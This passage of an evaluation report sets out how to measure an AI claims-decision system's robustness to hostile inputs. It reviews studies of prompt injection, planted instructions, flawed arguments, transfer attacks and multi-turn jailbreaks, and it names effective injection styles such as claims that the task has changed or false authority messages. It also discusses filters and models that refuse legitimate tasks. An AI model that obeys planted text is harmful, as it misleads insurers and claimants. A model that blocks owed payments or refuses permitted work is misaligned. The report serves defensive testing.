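| Planted instruction | Order inside an option's description | 96.6% | 21.1% | 20 |
| Structure | New order of options | 100% | 2.4% | 24 |
| Structure | New order of evidence | 100% | 72.0% | 107 |
| Structure | Extra option close to the right one | 18.8% | 8.3% | 8 |

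The overall 46.3% is an average over this particular mix of techniques, and the range across techniques matters more to an insurer. Rephrasing rarely worked, while adding a flawed argument worked on more than three-quarters of the questions. In one example, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev must choose what a complete answer has to contain. Jev chose "limit" with full confidence, but after someone added an argument that the number of cards depends on the balance, it chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. The 72% for reordered evidence comes from only 25 questions, so the true rate could be far lower or higher.

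Hu and colleagues measured how much the search contributes by comparing the generator's first proposal with the result of the full search on 465 question-technique pairs. The first proposal flipped 13.1% of the decisions, the first round of 24 queries flipped 29.0%, and the full search flipped 43.2%. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from making 24 attempts instead of one, and the other half from later rounds, which had both more attempts and feedback. Arguments and commands usually worked within the first round, whereas changing characters typically took hundreds of queries.

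The review is a weak point. DeepSeek Flash, the language model that generated most of the attacks, also voted on whether they were valid. At the stricter stage, GPT-6.1 had to confirm removals. On 50 successful versions, the stricter verdict matched labels from a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, only 74% of the time, so some of the 5,586 versions may still have a different correct answer from the original. If every version the review removed is counted as a failed attack, the overall success rate falls from 46.3% to 32.3%. That figure is probably too low, because a search limited to valid versions might have found others that worked.

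Jev itself supplied the reference answers for 586 of the 862 questions. It is bound to do well on these, which inflates its 92.9% accuracy when not under attack. If it repeated those answers in the test, it got about 215 of the other 276 questions right, or 78%. For any other model, accuracy on the 586 questions partly measures agreement with Jev.

Few of these answers seem to be plainly wrong. Three language-model agents answered all the questions without seeing any labels and disagreed with Jev on only seven, and Hu and colleagues replaced Jev's answers to five of those. The larger concern is that questions with a Jev label may be unusually easy for Jev. The earlier version used Jev's answer as the label only where five runs agreed. Fixed attacks changed 4.0% of decisions on those questions and 16.4% on questions that people had reviewed. The reviewed group contained all the questions on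 which Jev had been unstable, so a test set with a large share of Jev labels probably makes attacks look less successful than they would on a more ordinary mix of questions.

### Why the figures for Jev run from 1.8% to 92%

Published success rates for planted instructions on Jev differ by a factor of about fifty. Wang and colleagues write that explicit prompt injection steers only 1.8% of Jev's decisions, a figure from Wu and Lim. All the studies in the table tested the same product, and at least three tested the same version, jev-1.13.0.

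| Study | Attack | Success rate on Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Fixed command to take an unrelated action | 1.8% |
| Wu and Lim | The same, after a search of 24 queries | 3.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | One fixed template | 8.8% to 31.6% |
| Lan and colleagues | Any of four templates in either of two places | 54.4% |
| *Hidden Risks of Jev* | Fixed templates on three tasks | 0% to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claim that the task has changed, after a search | 92.0% |

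Search accounts for much of the gap between Lan and colleagues' results and Hu and colleagues' results. The generator's first proposal for a planted instruction worked about a quarter of the time, which is within Lan and colleagues' range for a single template. Lan and colleagues' 54.4% also reflects eight attempts per case, because a case counts as a flip if any template works in either place. Their combined rate for templates added to the material under judgment is 46.3%. The overall result in JevAdvBench is also 46.3%, but the two rates measure different things.

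Search can't explain the lowest figure, since Wu and Lim's own search only doubled it. Their search may have had so little effect because it chose among only 72 forms of the same command, which combined six openings, four endings and three options for how many times to repeat it. Hu and colleagues' generator, by contrast, wrote new passages of 30 to 180 words that could include misleading claims.

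The wrong answers also differed. Wu and Lim took cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for software agents. In each case, a user asks for something, a tool returns text containing a command, and Jev chooses whether to finish the user's task, use the same tool again or use the attacker's tool. The attacker's action, such as sending out an emergency service, usually has nothing to do with the user's request. In JevAdvBench, the wrong answer is another possible answer to the same question, so an attacker can argue for it.

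Wu and Lim's results also depend on how close the decision was before the search. In 13 cases, the safe action was behind the attacker's or led it by no more than ten percentage points, and after the search Jev chose the attacker's action in all 13. The amount of text the attacker controlled seems to matter too. Among cases with a wider lead, the attack worked in 4 of the 29 where the attacker had written most of the tool's output, but in only 1 of the 468 where the command was inside a longer text. Wu and Lim did this analysis after seeing the results, and 14 of the 18 successes involved the same emergency request, so the pattern needs to be confirmed on other cases.

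*Hidden Risks of Jev* shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on how well its wording suits the task. The paper used 200 invented cases for each of three tasks, and Jev decided all of them correctly without an attack. A text posing as a message from someone in authority sent 93.5% of support tickets to the wrong team but had no effect on Jev's decisions about whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription. A false statement that the task was already complete misrouted only 2.5% of the tickets but caused errors in 88.5% of the cancellation decisions. In Wu and Lim's cases, telling Jev to ignore all previous instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 1.8% to zero, while a similar command misrouted 96.5% of the support tickets in *Hidden Risks of Jev*.

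The strongest injection in *Hidden Risks of Jev* reached at least 97% on all three tasks without any feedback from Jev. It consisted of a claim that the existing information was wrong or out of date, followed by invented circumstances that supported the attacker's answer. Some of the changed answers may have been correct. For example, if a customer writes that an earlier fault report is out of date and the problem is now a double charge, the request should go to the billing team.

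None of these studies changed one design feature at a time, so we can't tell how much each feature contributes. The insurer's situation is closer to JevAdvBench than to Wu and Lim's cases, because "approve" is a possible answer to the insurer's question, a claimant can argue for it, and the claimant writes much of the file. The 1.8% should therefore give the insurer little reassurance.

### When the attacks were built against one model

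Suppose testers alter 1,000 claims, and two equally robust systems each fail on 10% of them, independently of each other. If the testers build the hostile set from only the 100 claims that the first system fails on, the first system will score zero on it and the second about 90%. The set would still be useful for improving the first system, but not for choosing between the two.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang and colleagues filtered test sets with 18 different models and found that the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model did the filtering. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models were based on the most doubtful labels.

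Similar effects probably influence comparisons of decision models. Lan and colleagues built their text edits with feedback from Jev, and the edits fooled Jev more often than they fooled any of the other five models. Their injection templates needed no feedback from any model, and on those Jev's 54.4% was third highest, after OpenJEV's 86.3% and AutoTrust's 64.6%. Edits and planted instructions are different threats, so the way the attacks were built isn't the only reason the ranking changed, but the change makes it unsafe to call Jev the weakest of the six.

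Hu and colleagues tried the attacks they had found against Jev on eight open models, without searching again. The attacks flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions, and two of the models did worse than Jev. How well an attack transferred depended on the technique. Changed characters flipped 24.1% of Jev's decisions but at most 12.7% of any open model's, probably because the search had found quirks of Jev. Flawed arguments flipped between 55.0% and 96.0% of the open models' decisions, and worked better on five of the eight models than on Jev. Because so many models share this weakness, it is unlikely to come from the training of any one of them.

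The eight models select answers differently, and this affected which attacks worked. Two score each option by how similar its numerical representation is to the question's. These two were the least likely to follow planted instructions, but an extra option close to the right one misled them 60.6% and 83.9% of the time, against 8.3% for Jev. Hu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning, which was used to train Jev, caused the vulnerability. Adding a stage of it to one small model left the attack success rate unchanged. Another model, given both reinforcement learning and reasoning, became more likely to follow planted instructions.

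Comparisons are fairer between models that weren't used to choose the cases. Lan and colleagues used six models to select cases and held out 24 others. All 24 made errors, so the attacks didn't depend only on quirks of the six. Comparing the 24 with each other is also fairer than comparing any of them with Jev, but it isn't perfectly neutral. A held-out model may resemble one of the six, since several decision models, including Kev and Strands Decider, are built on versions of Qwen.

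If the insurer can afford it, the better comparison is to run a new search against each candidate with the same budget. Wang and colleagues did this with LEVER, their argument-based attack. It flipped between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions of five other models, and Jev did better than each of them on the questions both had answered correctly. One of the five, Kev-4B, had looked slightly more robust than Jev in Hu and colleagues' transfer test (41.7% against 46.3%). But when LEVER searched against Kev-4B directly, the model flipped on 48% of the shared questions, compared with 29% for Jev. The new search explains only part of this reversal, because the two studies used different attacks and Kev-4B was already weaker than Jev against Hu and colleagues' added context.

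Transfer also helps attackers who get few attempts. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes a search for a single piece of text that would push many different cases towards the same answer. The search used a small open model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, in place of Jev, ran for six rounds with four proposals each, and never queried Jev. The resulting text steered at least 97% of Jev's decisions on each of the three tasks. These were easy, invented cases, and an insurer's questions may be harder to guess. Still, limiting the boiler owner to one or two attempts is a weaker safeguard than it seems if she can copy text that somebody else found by searching on another model.

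### From image classifiers to conversations

Researchers on image classifiers learned to distrust weak attacks some years earlier. They tested a defence by making tiny changes to an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. The attacks used the model's gradients to choose these changes, and some defences happened to make the gradients useless without making the model much harder to fool. In 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune, and tried it on more than 50 defended models. Measured robustness fell in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points, according to *AUTO-ART*, a review of this literature (Talluri, 2026).

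RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every defence with the same procedure, AutoAttack. AutoAttack searches for new changes to each image for every model, which is fairer than reusing images that fooled one particular model. The result is still only an upper limit on robustness, because a stronger attack could fool the model on more images. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

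The same thing happened with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence that stops a list of known attacks may still fail when the attacker rewords them.

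Wang and colleagues measured this difference on Jev. They added an instruction to treat outside comments as unverified opinions that must not change the answer, then replayed 75 LEVER attacks that had worked without it. The instruction blocked 41 of them, or 55%. When they ran the search again with the instruction in place, successes on 59 questions fell only from 20 to 14, or by 30%. An insurer that patches its system after a test should therefore repeat the search as well as replay the old attacks.

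With a chat model, an attacker can adapt within a single conversation. Cisco's 2026 study, as SC Media reports, covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts or take on a role. These are five of the models, which are no longer the newest from their makers:

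| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | +55.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.0 |

GPT-5.4 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single-prompt attacks but worse against multi-turn attacks. Turning on reasoning lowered Grok's multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones that resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks.

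Cisco tested base models as chatbots, so its percentages don't apply to a system that decides a claim once from a file. They are more relevant if the system asks the claimant for more information and then decides again, because each reply gives her another chance to adapt.

Cisco proposed that developers publish the multi-turn rate for each release, broken down by the attacker's strategy. It also suggested holding a new model for further safety review if it does more than three percentage points worse than its predecessor on the most successful types of injection or harmful content. It suggested a manual review for any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

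Small samples make such limits hard to apply. The study averaged about 97 conversations per model, so a change of three points in the multi-turn rate would be about three conversations. The 15-point rule also measures only the gap, so a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would pass. An insurer that adopted the rule would also need to set a maximum multi-turn rate.

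## The scores and what each one leaves out

Every score for a hostile set is a fraction, and testers differ on what they put in the denominator.

### Six formulas and two systems

In the table below, a correct base case is one the system decided correctly before the attack. For targeted success, suppose every attacker wanted a payment, and 30 of System A's 38 flips and 4 of System B's 12 resulted in a payment. The other flips resulted in a referral.

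| Score | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct clean cases ÷ all clean cases | 1,900/2,000 = 95% | 1,860/2,000 = 93% |
| Accuracy under attack | (correct base cases − flips) ÷ all hostile cases | 342/400 = 85.5% | 360/400 = 90% |
| Attack success rate | flips ÷ correct base cases | 38/380 = 10% | 12/372 = 3.2% |
| Relative performance drop | 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ accuracy on base cases) | 10% | 3.2% |
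| Targeted success | flips to the attacker's chosen outcome ÷ correct base cases | 30/380 = 7.9% | 4/372 = 1.1% |
| Worst case over attacks | correct base cases that at least one technique flips ÷ correct base cases | – | – |

The last row is empty because the insurer tried only one technique on each claim.

The relative performance drop equals the attack success rate here because both accuracies come from the same 400 claims and only changes from right to wrong affect the score. Suppose the attack also corrected five of the 20 base cases that A got wrong, and the tester gave A credit for them. A's accuracy under attack would rise to 347/400, or 86.75%, and its relative drop would fall to 8.7%, but its attack success rate would stay at 10%.

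Hu and colleagues report that Jev's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8% under attack, a relative drop of 42.1%. The first figure covers all 862 questions, but the second leaves out the 461 altered versions of questions that Jev had already got wrong. When they used the same questions for both, the drop was 45.7%. If those 461 versions counted as wrong, as the formula in the table requires, Jev's accuracy under attack would be about 49%.

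Targeted success can't exceed the ordinary attack success rate on the same cases, because it counts only the wrong answers the attacker wanted. An attacker who wants a payment, for example, gains nothing from a referral. Lan and colleagues found that planted instructions caused some wrong answer in 54.4% of Jev's cases and the attacker's chosen answer in 49.6%. Hu and colleagues' targeted rate for Jev, 64.5%, is higher than their overall 46.3% only because it excludes techniques such as misspelling and reordering, which aim at no particular answer and mostly have low success rates.

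### Why an inaccurate system can look robust

Suppose a third system correctly decides only 200 of the 400 base cases, all 200 of them easy, and flips on six of those 200. Its attack success rate is 3%, slightly better than B's. But it correctly decides only 194 of the 400 hostile cases, or 48.5%, so it would be a poor choice for the insurer.

Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues sent the attacks they had built against Jev to eight open models. These are four of the eight:

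| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| jevhome-E | 48.5% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| CLM v0.1 | 51.3% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 90.4% | 39.4% | 55.8% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 64.7% | 51.7% | 32.6% |

The two least accurate models have the lowest attack success rates of the eight. StartLux's answers flipped more often, but it still gave far more correct answers under attack. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate, since jevhome-ettin-1b has the highest rate. The two least accurate models' low rates also partly reflect real resistance to planted instructions.

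An insurer comparing two systems should look at accuracy under attack as well as attack success rate, or calculate each system's attack success rate using only the base cases that both systems decided correctly.

### Success per attempt and success per case

When a tester makes several attempts on each case, success can be measured per attempt or per case. Lan and colleagues define the per-attempt rate as successful attempts divided by all attempts, and the per-case rate as the share of cases on which at least one attempt succeeded. When they added each of four planted instructions to the material that Jev was judging, a single instruction worked 23% of the time on average, but at least one of the four worked in 46.3% of cases.

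The gap between the two rates can be much larger with more attempts. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario to plant an instruction that the model would follow while writing code or operating a computer. The first row and the last two rows below are for models that reason before they act, without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

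| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding, with reasoning | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, without reasoning | 17.44% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding, with reasoning | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use, with reasoning | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The last two rows have almost the same per-attempt rate, but Shade succeeded at least once in 33% of the coding scenarios and only 7% of the computer-use scenarios, where all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. If every coding attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, about 67% of the coding scenarios would have at least one success. The actual share was half that because the successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. A buyer therefore can't work out one rate from the other and should ask for both.

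Some tests report how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks selected from a red-teaming competition. The chance that an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chances were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that it left off its own models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in a set of software-development tasks succeeded 7.9% of the time within one attempt, 13.6% within five and 16.7% within ten. The attacking model had trained against GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker related model, so training against Sol itself might raise those rates.

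The boiler owner gets one or two attempts, so the rate after one attempt is a reasonable guide to her chances. The insurer should use a rate based on many attempts for the repair firm, which sends 200 invoices a year.

### The average technique and the best one

A's 10% is also an average over 40 techniques. Suppose three of them account for 27 of A's 38 flips, nine each, while each of B's 12 flips comes from a different technique. A repair firm that discovers one of those three techniques can get about nine in ten of its bad claims past A. No technique gets more than about one in ten past B. The 10% is the success rate of an attacker who picks techniques at random, but a determined attacker would repeat whatever worked.

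The worst case over attacks assumes an even better-informed attacker, who picks the right technique for each case. In JevAdvBench, at least one of the twelve techniques flipped Jev's decision on 91.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, about twice the average of 46.3%.

The 91.5% can be slightly lower than the 92.0% for Jev's weakest point alone, the claim that the task has changed, only because the two figures cover different questions. The 92.0% covers only questions for which that attack passed the review, while the 91.5% covers every question with at least one valid attack, including some for which only weaker techniques were left.

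To measure its own worst case, the insurer has to try every technique on the same claims. Ten base claims and 40 techniques would again make 400 hostile cases, although ten claims are too few for a reliable figure. Adding techniques can raise the worst case but never lower it, so a result from 12 techniques isn't comparable with one from 40. The worst case also overstates the danger from someone who can't find out which technique suits her claim.

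### Which way the errors go

Of the six scores, only targeted success distinguishes paying a false claim from delaying an honest one. The insurer can sort all its errors into three kinds: wrongful approvals, where the system pays a claim it should have refused or referred; wrongful refusals, where it refuses a claim it should have paid or referred; and needless referrals, where it sends a person a claim it should have settled itself.

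Suppose the two systems' errors divide like this:

| | A, clean | B, clean | A, hostile | B, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 45 | 15 | 42 | 8 |
| Wrongful refusals | 35 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Needless referrals | 20 | 100 | 12 | 28 |
| All errors | 100 | 140 | 58 | 40 |

B has lower clean accuracy than A only because it refers too many claims to staff. On past claims, it makes 40 wrong payments and refusals, compared with A's 80.

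A's rate of wrongful approvals also depends on the denominator. Its 45 wrongful approvals are 2.25% of all 2,000 past claims, but if only 300 of those claims should not be paid, the 45 are 15% of the claims that could have been wrongly approved.

Hostile cases alone can't show that a system refuses too much, because most attackers want a payment they shouldn't get. Suppose "refuse" is the correct outcome for 380 of the insurer's 400 hostile cases. A system that refused every claim would have 95% accuracy under attack and an attack success rate of zero, beating B on both. Its clean accuracy would be 15% at most, which would make the problem obvious. But a system that refuses only suspicious claims is harder to spot. If honest look-alikes make up 1% of claims and the system wrongly refuses 60% of them, its overall clean accuracy falls by no more than 0.6 percentage points, and only the separate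 results for look-alikes reveal the problem.

Anthropic's results for Claude Code, its programming tool, show this trade-off in current models. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. But Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of harmless and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses), while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. A buyer who saw only the scores on malicious requests would choose Sonnet 5. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 also notes that the model refuses malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but refuses more requests that it should accept.

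### Software that has to finish a task

Some systems also carry out tasks, such as reading an invoice and paying it. An instruction hidden in a repairer's invoice might tell the software to send the money to a different account. The software has to block that payment and still pay the repairer.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, proposed three measures for AI agents that do such work:

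- *Task success* is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Task success under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- *Attacker success* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

AgentDojo simulates office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. Its first version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attacked cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. Ordinary code checks the result, such as whether money left the account. This avoids relying on a language model judge, which an attacker's planted instruction might also fool.

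The second and third measures don't add up to 100%, because an agent can complete both tasks or neither. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity work, reports results for a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 64 attacked cases. From its counts, the four possible results are:

| | Attacker failed | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 35 | 8 |
| User's task not completed | 11 | 10 |

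Attacker success is 18 out of 64, or 28%. Task success under attack, as Debenedetti and colleagues define it, is 35 out of 64, or 55%. But they count every completed user task, even when the attacker also succeeded, which would give 43 out of 64, or 67%. If attacker success were the only score, the 11 cases in the bottom left would count as good results, although the agent did nothing useful in them.

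A filter that stops the agent whenever a document looks suspicious can produce many such cases, because it blocks the user's task along with the attack. In *CT0*, one guard model reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64 cases, but the number of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 23 to 13 of 32. A second guard did better on both counts, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks. A filter based on fixed text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 when it had no guard. The samples are small, but the first guard and the filter both caused large drops in completed tasks.

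Other recent results vary as widely. *Kairos* (2026) reports that two existing defences kept attacker success low but completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of tasks under attack. The paper's own defence cut attacker success from 47.0% to 2.7% and raised task success under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%, but on more open-ended tasks it lowered task success under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defence called DRIFT cut attacker success against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.4% to 3.9% and raised task success under attack from 40.1% to 54.8%. Help Net Security reports that in the PIPETTE study, an agent behind a filter finished 16.19% of tasks under one attack, compared with 58.10% for an agent retrained to resist attacks.

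Weak agents can also look safe because they can't carry out the attacker's task. In the original 2024 results, Command R+ had an attacker success rate of about 1% but completed only 25% of tasks when not under attack, while GPT-4o completed 69% and had an attacker success rate of 48%. Those models are out of date, but the problem remains. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a method for training models on several goals at once and compares it with standard training, using a small model tested on 21 ordinary tasks and 390 attacked cases. Standard training reduced attacker success to zero, but the agent completed only 11 of the ordinary tasks. With the new method, attacker success was 1.5% and the agent completed 20 of them.

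Anthropic's prompt-injection results for Opus 5 show only how often attacks succeeded. In browser tests, its strongest safeguards reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 11 of 129 to 0, but the results don't show how many users' tasks the agent still finished. *Climbing the Hill* reports both attack success and task completion for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 78.1% of the software-development tasks while under attack.

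The insurer has a similar problem when someone other than the claimant plants the text. If a repairer hides an instruction in the invoice for a genuine burst pipe, a filter that refuses the claim blocks the instruction but also denies the claimant money she is owed. The hostile set therefore needs some cases where the correct outcome is to pay.

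## How many cases are needed

System A's attack success rate of 10% comes from 38 flips in 380 base cases. If the testers had written another 400 hostile claims in the same way, they would probably have got a slightly different figure. The number of cases the insurer needs depends on how much of this chance variation it can accept.

### A range around the measured rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10%, from 7.0% to 13.0%.

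That formula works badly near zero. If no attack succeeds, p is zero and so is the standard error, and the interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. It includes every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. The limits are

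(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The interval is 7.4% to 13.4% for A's 38 flips in 380 cases and 1.9% to 5.6% for B's 12 flips in 372. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases.

### When no attack succeeds

A system that resists all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of 1%. If the cases are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

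The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The upper limit on the attack success rate is then about 2.3%. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks failed in all 20 scenarios when the planted instruction reached the agent at its fourth or fifth turn. With so few scenarios, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from zero to 16%.

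Some software reports no uncertainty when a test finds no failures. Li and colleagues tested forged approval fields on the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged, and none got through. They report an interval of zero to zero because they used a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the observed results. If those results contain no failures, the new samples can't contain any either. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.8% for the failure rate.

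### Why ten rewordings are not ten cases

All these formulas assume independent cases, and ten claims that repeat the neighbour's remark in different words are not independent. A system will probably resist all ten if it ignores what neighbours say, and may fail on most if it doesn't.

The loss of information depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two cases that use the same technique. If each result has variance v, the number of flips among m such cases has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which equals mv × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The factor in brackets is the design effect. With ten cases per technique and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the insurer's 400 cases give about as much information as 108 independent ones. A's interval widens to roughly 5.6% to 17.3%.

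At the same correlation, new techniques add far more information than new rewordings:

| Techniques | Cases per technique | Total cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 119 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 182 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With 40 techniques, no number of rewordings could bring the equivalent above 133.

The 0.3 correlation is an assumption, but the insurer can estimate the actual value from its own results. If three techniques account for 27 of A's 38 flips, the correlation is about 0.6, and A's 380 cases give only about as much information as 60 independent ones. A's measured flip rate then depends heavily on which techniques the testers chose. If they had left those three out, A would have flipped on 11 of about 350 claims, or 3.1%, and looked as robust as B.

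Questions in published tests can provide less information than their number suggests when they share a passage or scenario. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and found that the standard error was three times larger once he allowed for the grouping. Its 9,622 questions therefore provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. JevAdvBench's 72% success rate with reordered evidence comes from 25 questions based on at most five scenarios. Hu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios and report an interval of 33% to 100%, whereas treating the questions as independent gives about 52% to 86%.

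A large number of attempts can come from few environments. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and three other models in a browser, with roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result. It allowed its attacker 100 attempts per environment, so the attempts for each result could have come from as few as 22 to 32 environments.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if attempts always succeed on one case in ten and never on the others, the average success rate per attempt is still 10%, and the attacker succeeds on only 10% of cases even after ten attempts at each.

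The average is the same in these situations, so the tester has to record each attempt on each case. The most useful figure is the share of cases that fail on the second attempt, among those that resisted the first. That share is 10% if attempts are independent and zero if the same cases always fail. The tester can still calculate it if the search stops at its first success. The attempts should use different texts, because sending the same text again mostly measures the system's randomness.

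Recent results for AI agents mostly lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for up to 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes Anthropic's newer competition-based results for Opus 4.8. The last column below shows the rates that independent attempts would have produced from the same starting rate.

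| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

For Opus 4.5, assuming that attempts are independent predicts the attack success rate fairly well at ten attempts but poorly at 100, probably because the attacker has already succeeded on the weaker cases by then. The success rate also depends on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed.

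An attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed more often than if the attempts were independent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection and then allowing up to 64 attempts in all. Against Kimi K2, the fixed injection worked on 0.59% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 32% of tasks, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 95.4%. Testing only the fixed injection would also have ranked GPT-5.5 as more robust than Sonnet 5, since it worked on 0.49% of tasks compared with 2.05%, but the adaptive attack worked on 65.2% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.7% against Sonnet 5.

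The attack success rate can also keep rising late in a search. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating agents to look for injections that would make a model call an unrelated tool. Against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without its external defences, the agents succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320. Stopping at 150 would have missed 21 of those 34 successes.

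### Running the same case again

Some decisions change without any attack. The noise floor counts only such changes to a wrong answer, and Hu and colleagues measured it at 0.17% for Jev, with a Wilson interval of 0.07% to 0.43%. When Li and colleagues sent unaltered cases again, Jev's action changed on 1.0% of moderation cases and on no phishing emails, while the general-purpose language models changed theirs on 4.0% to 8.6%. Li and colleagues' figures count changes in either direction, so the noise floor may be lower.

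If System A had a noise floor of 4%, about 15 of its 38 flips would have happened even if the testers had resent the base cases unaltered. Testers can measure the noise floor by sending each base case several times as a control.

Repeat runs cannot replace new cases, so running 400 cases three times is less informative than running 1,200 different cases once. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. Repeats reduce only the second part. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. For a system whose answers vary as little as Jev's, repeats add very little,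 and the money is better spent on new techniques.

Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get a steadier score. The insurer should test at the temperature it will use for real claims.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

On the 400 hostile claims, A's accuracy under attack is 85.5% and B's is 90%. The Wilson intervals are about 82% to 89% and 87% to 93%, so they overlap. But both systems decided the same claims, and the insurer can learn more by comparing them claim by claim. Suppose the results were:

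| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 320 | 22 |
| A wrong | 40 | 18 |

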